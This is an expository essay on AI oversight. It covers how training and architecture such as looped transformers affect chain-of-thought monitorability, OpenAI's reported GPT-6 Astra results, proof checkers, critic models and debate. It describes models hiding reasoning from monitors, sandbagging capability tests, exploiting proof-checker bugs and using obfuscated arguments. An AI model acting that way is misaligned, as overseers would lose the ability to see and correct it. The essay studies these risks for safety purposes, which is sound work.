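Long chains of thought are expensive to run, so developers have reason to reward short ones. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of such a reward on GPT-OSS-120B. The model wrote eight responses to each science question and earned a point for each correct one. If all eight were correct, any response longer than the median lost part of its point, and the longest lost all of it. For example, if the median was 400 tokens and the maximum was 1,000, a response of 700 tokens earned half a point.

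After 200 training steps, the median chain of thought on one set of science questions had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. The researchers tested the model on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects) and AIME (competition mathematics). Their monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 4, is the square root of legibility times coverage, so a chain of thought scores highly only if both are high.

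| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Monitorability before | Monitorability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 44.3% | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | 75.5% | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| AIME | 77.9% | 58.8% | 3.87 | 3.63 |

Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on performance as slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for AIME, where the model lost 19 points, 17 of them within the first hundred steps. Accuracy and monitorability fell together, so a developer who let the model write more would have done better on both. In this experiment, keeping the reasoning monitorable would have meant giving up the computation saved by shorter text.

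In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of public models, longer reasoning also tended to be more useful to the small, weaker models that read it, with a correlation of 0.68. Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh of twelve for usefulness, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. The more accurate models still tended to be less useful after the researchers controlled for length.

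More text takes longer to check, though, and someone reading 5,716 tokens of reasoning may skim, so the results probably apply better to automated monitors than to people. Even with an automated monitor, the developer has to pay for the monitor to read the extra text as well as for the model to write it.

### When monitorability comes cheaply

Ordinary reinforcement learning may damage monitorability less than many researchers feared. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest training runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which also used g-mean², found that rewarding correct answers can make a model easier to monitor even when monitorability itself isn't rewarded. Two runs can't rule out harm from much longer training, and by November 2026 OpenAI expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through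 their chains of thought (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

A developer can also request more reasoning only when a case looks doubtful. In the 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the chain of thought that each question produced. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. Giving the monitor just the model's reply helped less, so the benefit came largely from the chain of thought. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

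Anwar and colleagues trained models to be easier to monitor by rewarding chains of thought that carry a lot of information about the output that follows. They did not reward a monitor's approval, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The training procedure calculates how probable each output is after its own chain of thought and after each of the others. The reward is

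log(probability after its own chain of thought ÷ average probability after all of them)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output consisting of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading that particular chain of thought would tell a monitor nothing extra about it.

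A model might earn this reward by inventing a code in which, say, an odd opening word stands for a certain answer. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that training concentrates on the rest.

They applied this training to the model that had learned to be brief, with these results under the looser of two limits on how far its outputs could change:

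| Benchmark | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy after brevity training | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 80% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME | 24% | 73% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

The model regained part of its monitorability and some accuracy, but lost about a fifth to a quarter of its token savings. It remained less accurate than the original model on all three benchmarks. Recovery was weakest on AIME, whose problems are unlike the science questions used in training, and accuracy there remained nearly 14 points below the original.

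The monitorability scores warrant some caution because the differences between them are small and come from one AI rater. For example, a separate table in the paper lists this recovered model at 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, below the 3.480 that the main text reports for it *before* recovery. The two figures probably come from different rounds of scoring.

The original GPT-OSS-120B lost almost no accuracy when the researchers gave it the same training. Its accuracy fell from 50.4 to 49.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, but rose from 78.6 to 79.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 77.9 to 80.8 on AIME. However, its average chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 115. Under the stricter limit it grew to only 81, and accuracy on all three benchmarks stayed at least as high as before.

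The best evidence that training a model can help its monitor comes from a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Anwar and colleagues had monitors read part of the model's reasoning about harmful requests and predict whether it would go on to give an unsafe answer. They scored the monitors by the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 50 percent for guessing. For one small monitor, training the model raised this score from 60.5 to 70.2 percent on one set of requests, from 64.1 to 67.4 on another and from 61.3 to 66.1 on a third. Unsafe answers became less common on the first two sets but slightly more common on the third, so better behavior by the model doesn't fully explain the monitor's improvement.

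A monitor that scores 70 percent, where guessing would score 50, still makes many mistakes. These were also controlled experiments with fairly small public models, and Anwar and colleagues say it remains to be shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training. A developer who improved monitorability and then rewarded speed or short answers might have to repeat the work.

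## How better models come to reason without writing it down

Training can make a chain of thought more informative, but it can't stop a network from doing some of its reasoning in its layers, where readers can't see it. Models can now do much more of this *unwritten reasoning*, because better training lets a network do more in each pass through its layers and some designs let it run longer before it writes the next word. As a result, when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the chain of thought, that is weaker evidence that there was nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning.

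### Following a parcel

Suppose a model has a list that shows, for each worker in an office, which colleague they pass parcels to. Anna has a parcel, and the question is who has it after twelve handovers. The network has 48 layers and needs 12 of them to work out one handover. (These figures are invented, and real networks don't divide their work so neatly.)

In one pass, the network can follow the parcel through four handovers. If there are more and it has to answer immediately, it can only guess, and the reader sees a single name that is probably wrong.

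With a chain of thought, the model writes that Ben has the parcel after four handovers, reads that back and continues from there. It then writes that Chloe has it after eight and Dev after twelve. A reader can check each name against the list, and would notice if the model started following a different parcel.

A *looped transformer* can reach the answer without these notes. Before writing anything, it runs its internal state, a long list of numbers, through the same layers repeatedly. Three passes cover all twelve handovers, and it writes "Dev". This technique is also called *recurrent depth*.

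Better training can have the same effect without a change in design. If the network learned to work out a handover in 4 layers instead of 12, it could follow all twelve handovers in one pass. It might also learn a shortcut, such as working out where every worker's parcel would be after two handovers, then combining those results to find where it would be after four and then eight.

| Method | Layers between readable words | Handovers followed | What the reader sees |
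|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 48 | 4 | A guess |
| One pass, better training | 48 | 12 | "Dev" |
| Three loops | 144 | 12 | "Dev" |
| Written chain of thought | 48 | 12 | "Ben", "Chloe", "Dev" |

Recurrent depth is a form of *latent reasoning*, or reasoning in internal states rather than text. In a more radical form, the model would pass its internal state, instead of a written word, from one step to the next, so it could reason at any length without writing anything readable. This could be more efficient, because a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, and an internal state can carry far more. Researchers call such unreadable reasoning "neuralese" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

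Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a way to compare designs by their *opaque serial depth*, based on an idea from researchers at Google DeepMind. This depth is roughly the longest series of dependent steps that a network can run without producing anything readable. If each layer counts as one step, the looped network has a depth of 144 and the others have 48. Depth measures what a design allows, which may differ from what a model has learned to do. For example, both single-pass networks have the same depth, but the better-trained one follows three times as many handovers.

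### What loops add, and what they cost

Looped networks can be very good at puzzles. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard sudokus. It kept improving when the researchers ran it for more than 20,000 steps. Ordinary looped networks can get worse with more loops because later passes overwrite correct deductions, so the researchers added a mechanism that preserves earlier results.

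A small sudoku solver can do far less than a language model that can run a company's servers. The language models in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) have up to 1.6 billion parameters, and the paper notes that each extra loop makes a model more expensive to train and use. Loops can still save money overall, because they let a smaller network do work that would otherwise require a larger one or a longer chain of thought.

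The amount of computation that looping requires is also falling. In a looped language model, the state after each loop can produce a prediction of the next word, but the standard method uses only the last state. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) compares the last prediction with an earlier one to choose a better word. This raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 61.9 to 73.3 percent without further training. It also let models run half as many loops with no loss of accuracy, which cut computation by 22.5 to 48.2 percent.

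A developer could use those earlier predictions to inspect the loops, but they would be a poor substitute for written notes. They show only which word the model would have written if it had stopped sooner. In the parcel example, the first loop might produce "Ben", or a guess at the final answer that doesn't show the route.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure this ability by telling a model to answer immediately and finding the hardest questions it can still manage. They usually report a *time horizon*, which is how long a person typically takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. In December 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) The horizon had been doubling every nine months.

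Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, which implies that GPT-2 could answer only questions that take a person a second or two.

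Until GPT-4, horizons with and without written reasoning grew at a similar rate. Since then, the horizon with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast as the one without. Each year, models could do more without writing out their reasoning, but the hardest tasks they could do depended increasingly on writing it out.

A model with a three-minute horizon can't necessarily carry out every three-minute plan without writing down its reasoning. It answers only half of the three-minute questions correctly, and many of them test knowledge that a model can recall instantly. But these tests may also underestimate what a model can do. In earlier work, Greenblatt found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved performance, even though the model still wrote no reasoning. Redwood Research treats its figures as a lower bound on how much a model could reason without revealing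 it.

### The link with perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts each token in a sample of text, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct next tokens, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

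Predicting text well sometimes requires reasoning. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to recall or compute the product, 408, without writing out the steps first. Training that lowers perplexity may therefore also improve a model's ability to reason within each forward pass. But perplexity also falls when a model learns more facts or gets better at matching an author's style, so it is a rough measure of reasoning ability.

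draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after initial training and what its finished version can do without written reasoning. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI likewise found that lower perplexity improved this ability, and that some changes in architecture did too.

A correlation across models can't show how much lower perplexity contributes by itself, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger and may differ in their training data. Perplexity figures are comparable only when researchers use the same text and allow for differences in how models split it into tokens.

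### A second warning sign

OpenAI also tracks *controllability*, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A model with little control over its written reasoning would probably struggle to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported scores between 0.1 and 15.4 percent for the models it tested, and found that controllability fell with more training after the initial stage. This was reassuring because developers expected to do much more reinforcement learning. But by November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability, which largely removed that reassurance.

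OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, based on their controllability and their ability without written reasoning, which it calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both measure what a model *can* do when asked, which may differ from what it does unprompted. A model may still write everything out even if it can solve half-hour problems without doing so, and it may have no reason to control its reasoning even if it can. Low scores are more informative because they mean hard tasks still require writing.

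Developers therefore also need to test monitors directly, as OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do. AISI measured several properties that monitoring depends on while testing advanced models before release, and Taylor and colleagues drew on those measurements when they found in December 2026 that many of these properties were weakening. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, so it is more important that people can follow what a system is doing and work out what went wrong after an incident.

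### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI had used the technique for part of the network.

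OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. According to Hashim, the number was meant to reassure people because GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

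The limit on depth rules out the most extreme fears, because Astra can't run thousands of loops between words, as the sudoku solver does between a puzzle and its answer. But we can't infer from the limit how much Astra does with the depth it has. In the parcel example, better training tripled the number of handovers without adding depth, and a network that was also twice as deep would cover six times as many handovers as the original.

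When Astra came out, OpenAI's tests showed it was harder to monitor than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these results at length from the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI compared three monitors. One was given the task and the chain of thought, another was given the task and the model's actions and outputs, and the third was given all of these.

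The monitor that relied on the chain of thought caught less of Astra's misbehavior, partly because Astra wrote less. On some tests, though, monitorability remained almost perfect. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI told reporters that it hadn't intended the model to write out its reasoning less often.

Controllability had also risen sharply. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the share in which the model followed the instructions was as follows:

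| Model | Chains of thought successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. If Greenblatt's trend had continued from Opus 4.5, the best models would have reached only about seven minutes by then. The Institute cautioned that its estimate may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the test problems during training. The Institute had little time and couldn't complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when it works as an agent.

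### Watching what the model does

Monitoring actions still worked. The monitor that had access to Astra's actions but not its reasoning did better than it had with earlier models. The system OpenAI uses in practice covers both, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said it still worked reliably. An agent has to issue a command to delete files or send money, and a monitor can examine that command however the agent decided on it.

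OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write down. Astra solved extra mathematics problems while working on another task, but a monitor looking for this caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be mostly limited to misbehavior that requires no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with the innocent parts of a harmful project, as with the earlier example of the agent that builds a sound payment system and plants one flaw in it.

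Some misbehavior leaves no suspicious action. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities looks the same as one that can't do the task. OpenAI found that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. Action monitoring is therefore a good defence against an agent that breaks something, but a poor way to find out what a model can do or why it behaved well.

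### Capability, training or architecture?

Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, and said that it came neither from changes in architecture nor from training that directly targeted the chain of thought. In an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave a more varied explanation:

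- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep the reasoning itself free of such pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

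The first depends more on how people use models than on how intelligent the models are. A developer might be able to address it by keeping a model's private notes separate from its messages, though this would sacrifice some convenience or performance.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that it can't explain all of it. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, and nobody seems to have predicted it. The post also points out that OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. It adds that recurrent depth must have had some effect, even if OpenAI considers that effect minimal. Training data could be another cause, because it may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

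The trend with perplexity can help test these explanations, because if a model does much more without writing than its perplexity predicts, something else must have contributed. The figures here come from an AI-written summary of draganover's post, Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), and are only as reliable as that summary. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, and Astra appears to follow the trend. In the post, the line is fitted only to earlier models, and Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra lies about 8 above it on another.

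Fitting a trend line with an unusual model included pulls the line towards that model, so leaving Astra out is the better test. If the figures are right, they are fairly strong evidence that lower perplexity was not the only cause. They don't show that recurrent depth was another cause, since Astra's training data and reinforcement learning may also have been unusual. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because a handful of models gives a poor estimate of how much models normally vary.

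A much better test would be to train two models on the same data with the same computing power, one with loops and one without, and compare how well monitors do with each. Outsiders can't do this. They also can't repeat the simpler tests on Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version that answers without reasoning. On the current evidence, capability probably explains much of the decline, and architecture or training probably explains some of the rest.

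### What readable reasoning would then cost

If loops caused most of the problem, a developer could leave them out. The model would cost somewhat more to run or be somewhat less capable, but the developer could still improve it in other ways. If a particular kind of training had increased controllability, the developer could look for a replacement. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse that increase in future models.

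If general capability is the cause, keeping the reasoning in writing requires a much larger sacrifice. To make sure that the model in the parcel example writes down "Ben" and "Chloe", the developer would have to keep the network that can follow only four handovers in a pass. That network is worse at everything it does in one pass, including the many tasks where nobody needs to read its reasoning. The developer would lose part of what makes a new model better, and would lose more with each generation.

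This also affects the option of using a smaller model that thinks for longer, which OpenAI said in 2025 could be done with little loss of capability. A developer could keep the network's ability in a single pass fixed and make progress only through longer written reasoning. Progress wouldn't necessarily stop, because time horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast as those without it since GPT-4. But part of that growth probably came from better networks, and a developer who stopped improving the network would lose that part. If competitors' networks kept improving, the developer's model would need more and more written reasoning to match them.

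Freezing perplexity might not be enough either, because a network with the same perplexity could still do more reasoning without writing it down if its developer added loops. A developer who wanted to keep reasoning readable would have to limit both perplexity improvements and loops, and would need to measure unwritten reasoning directly to know whether the limits worked.

Besides the model that had learned to be brief, Anwar and colleagues tested their method of training for monitorability on two others. One had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and the other's reasoning had become less monitorable after training on artificial documents. Both became more monitorable, which suggests that developers can repair some of the damage that training does to a chain of thought. But the method doesn't reduce what the network can do without writing its reasoning down.

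Capability may also be less useful if nobody can monitor it. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal workings, but expects that a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress. A developer that can't tell whether its improved model is safe may have to delay the model's release or restrict what it can do, leaving unused some of the capability gained by giving up readable reasoning.

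## When proof checkers and other AIs do the checking

Developers who don't want to limit a model's abilities to keep its reasoning readable need a way to check its work without reading that reasoning. In mathematics, a computer can already check every step of a formal proof, whether the proof came from a clear argument, unreadable internal states or a lucky guess. The most capable prover is as easy to check as any other, so developers have little reason to give up accuracy. For most other work, they have to use AI models as critics, which are far easier to fool than proof checkers.

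### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

For example, an AI might be asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for whole numbers *m* and *n*, there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof has to supply *k* and show that the equation holds. If the AI offers *k* = *m* + *n*, the kernel confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). If the AI offers *k* = *m* × *n*, the kernel rejects the proof because the equation doesn't hold in general. Nobody needs to see the many other ideas the AI may have tried first.

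Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker rejects anything invalid and makes them try again. The checker therefore catches close to 100 percent of invalid proofs, even if the prover is trying to deceive it. The verifiers in prover-verifier games offer no such guarantee, because they can be tested only against attacks that researchers think of.

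The kernel can have bugs, though. The September release of Lean (2026) fixed three *soundness* issues that AI-driven attacks on the kernel had exposed. Such bugs could let someone prove a false statement, and training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted would also reward it for exploiting them. One defence is to run a second, separately written kernel, since a fake proof would then have to pass both.

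Lean's Comparator tool can do this. It also checks a submitted proof against a separately written statement and a list of permitted axioms. Otherwise a prover could alter the theorem slightly or add it as an axiom, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a checked proof establishes its statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses.

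### A proof checked in a day

Waves can focus very strongly, but in 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that they can't stay that way for long, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case of this conjecture, called the local smoothing conjecture, in 2019.

OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The key was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The result also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction, and mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

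OpenAI had a checked proof before it asked outside experts how to release the result. Without a proof checker, specialists would have had to work through an unfamiliar argument line by line before anyone could rely on it. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

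Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part of checking it. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, took from December 2020 to July 2022. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how Armstrong and collaborators translated a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. The Lean version is about 270,000 lines long, but people don't have to read it because a computer checks it.

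### Proofs about software

A formal statement can also describe what a program does, for example that a function sorts any list. A proof shows that the statement holds for every input it covers, not only the inputs someone tests. Such proofs once took so much work that few developers attempted them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs far cheaper, so that developers can verify much more of their software. AI also makes the proofs more necessary, because without them people would have to review the code it writes.

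Suppose an AI proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This would be useful, because attackers often exploit memory errors. But the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and the library could still return wrong answers. Someone has to decide which properties are worth proving and notice which ones are missing.

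Such a proof also assumes that everything the program runs on works. When a tester attacked one program verified in Lean, the tester found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One let an attacker stop the program from responding, which no specification ruled out. The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. That seems right for properties that people can state precisely, since fatigue affects human reviewers but not the proof checker's kernel. Proof is less reassuring against deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur would target a property that nobody had specified.

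### Whether the statement says what people meant

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert would spot that mistake at once, but other statements take far more work to check. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases on the list.

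The best evidence that this statement is correct is that the AI proved it. If one of the groups were wrongly defined, the list would probably leave out a real group, and the statement would be false. But the proof doesn't help rule out mistakes that make the statement weaker, because a weaker statement is easier to prove and Lean still accepts the proof.

The Lean code may also prove something other than the advertised result. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, Xena reported that in about 38 of 290 cases with some Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem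 open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but anyone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought it did.

Even so, reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the statement of the theorem takes only a few once Lean has the basic definitions. A stronger prover doesn't make the statement harder to read. This is the main reason formal proof may keep working as an oversight method when the AI is far more capable than its overseer.

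### Whether anyone understands the result

Even specialists can fail to understand a proof that has been checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an OpenAI paper explains routine steps at length but covers the important one too quickly. Yuen acknowledges the Lean proof but says it gives no understanding. People can even check a proof without fully understanding it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment did this when they verified and simplified Scholze's proof with Lean as a guide.

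Understanding can also come later. OpenAI's October release included a proof that *Landau-Siegel zeros*, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes mathematicians competing to find the simplest version. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra, and others used AI to rework it further. A version by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, is three pages long.

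This resembles the split between a solver and a translator, in which one model finds the answer by any method that works and another explains it. If the original has a checked proof, a mistake in the explanation can't make the theorem false. Mathematicians can also wait a few weeks for a readable version, but a company that must decide today whether to act on an AI's advice often can't, and it needs to know what the advice assumes.

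### Critics for work that has no proof

Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a summary fair or a business plan sound. A developer can instead train a model to criticise such work, so that the overseer has specific objections to consider.

In an early OpenAI study of this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, using examples written by people. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to fault.

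The researchers also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong. The results suggested that even large models might detect flaws that they couldn't, or didn't, put into words. For example, a model might give a summary a low score because the summary reverses the meaning of one sentence, but mention only the awkward style when asked for criticism. An overseer who relies on the criticism would miss the error.

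The remedy depends on the cause. If the model can't express the flaws it detects, more practice at writing criticism may help. If it has learned not to mention certain flaws, rewarding criticism that people find helpful may not be enough, because people can't reward criticism the model never gives. A second model rewarded for exposing those flaws might work better.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one has won. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

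Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic disputes one step, which uses outside code, and the first AI cites that code's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

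Debate can narrow a dispute quickly. Suppose a calculation has a million steps and one is wrong. If the critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, the judge has only one step to check after 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle much harder problems than by reading a proof alone, including problems whose full solution would take far too long to write out.

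"AI safety via debate" also reports a toy version of debate that used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly. When two AIs argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, it identified 88.9 percent correctly.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

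Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater can find the error. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know there is an error, but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to pick the range that contains the factor, then the right part of that range, and so on, which amounts to finding the factor. Factoring such numbers is hard enough that some encryption relies on the difficulty, so the honest debater will almost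 certainly lose despite knowing that the original claim is false.

In earlier experiments, such arguments had appeared without anyone planning them. One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read all of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the second debater give probabilities instead of hunting for the error:

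1. The *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* says how likely those claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true while recognizing that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges 90 percent as too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the factor,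 as long as its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to any dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win if it can answer all of its smaller claims correctly and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probability of each claim have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The researchers measure stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4.

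Long chains of deduction do badly here because a single mistake breaks them. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the argument divides into smaller claims. Halving a million-step calculation 20 times gives ρ = 2 and *d* = 20, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. Random variation in training could easily obscure a reward that small. The method is therefore better suited to arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence than to long proofs, which are what proof checkers handle best.

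The estimator can defeat an argument that is true but unstable, so the method gives up some correct answers for safety. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake. The theorems assume that training finds nearly the best strategies and that people judge the final claims correctly, which only experiments can test.

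### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as an AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini* from getting past it. They rated the players with *Elo* scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 10 games in 11.

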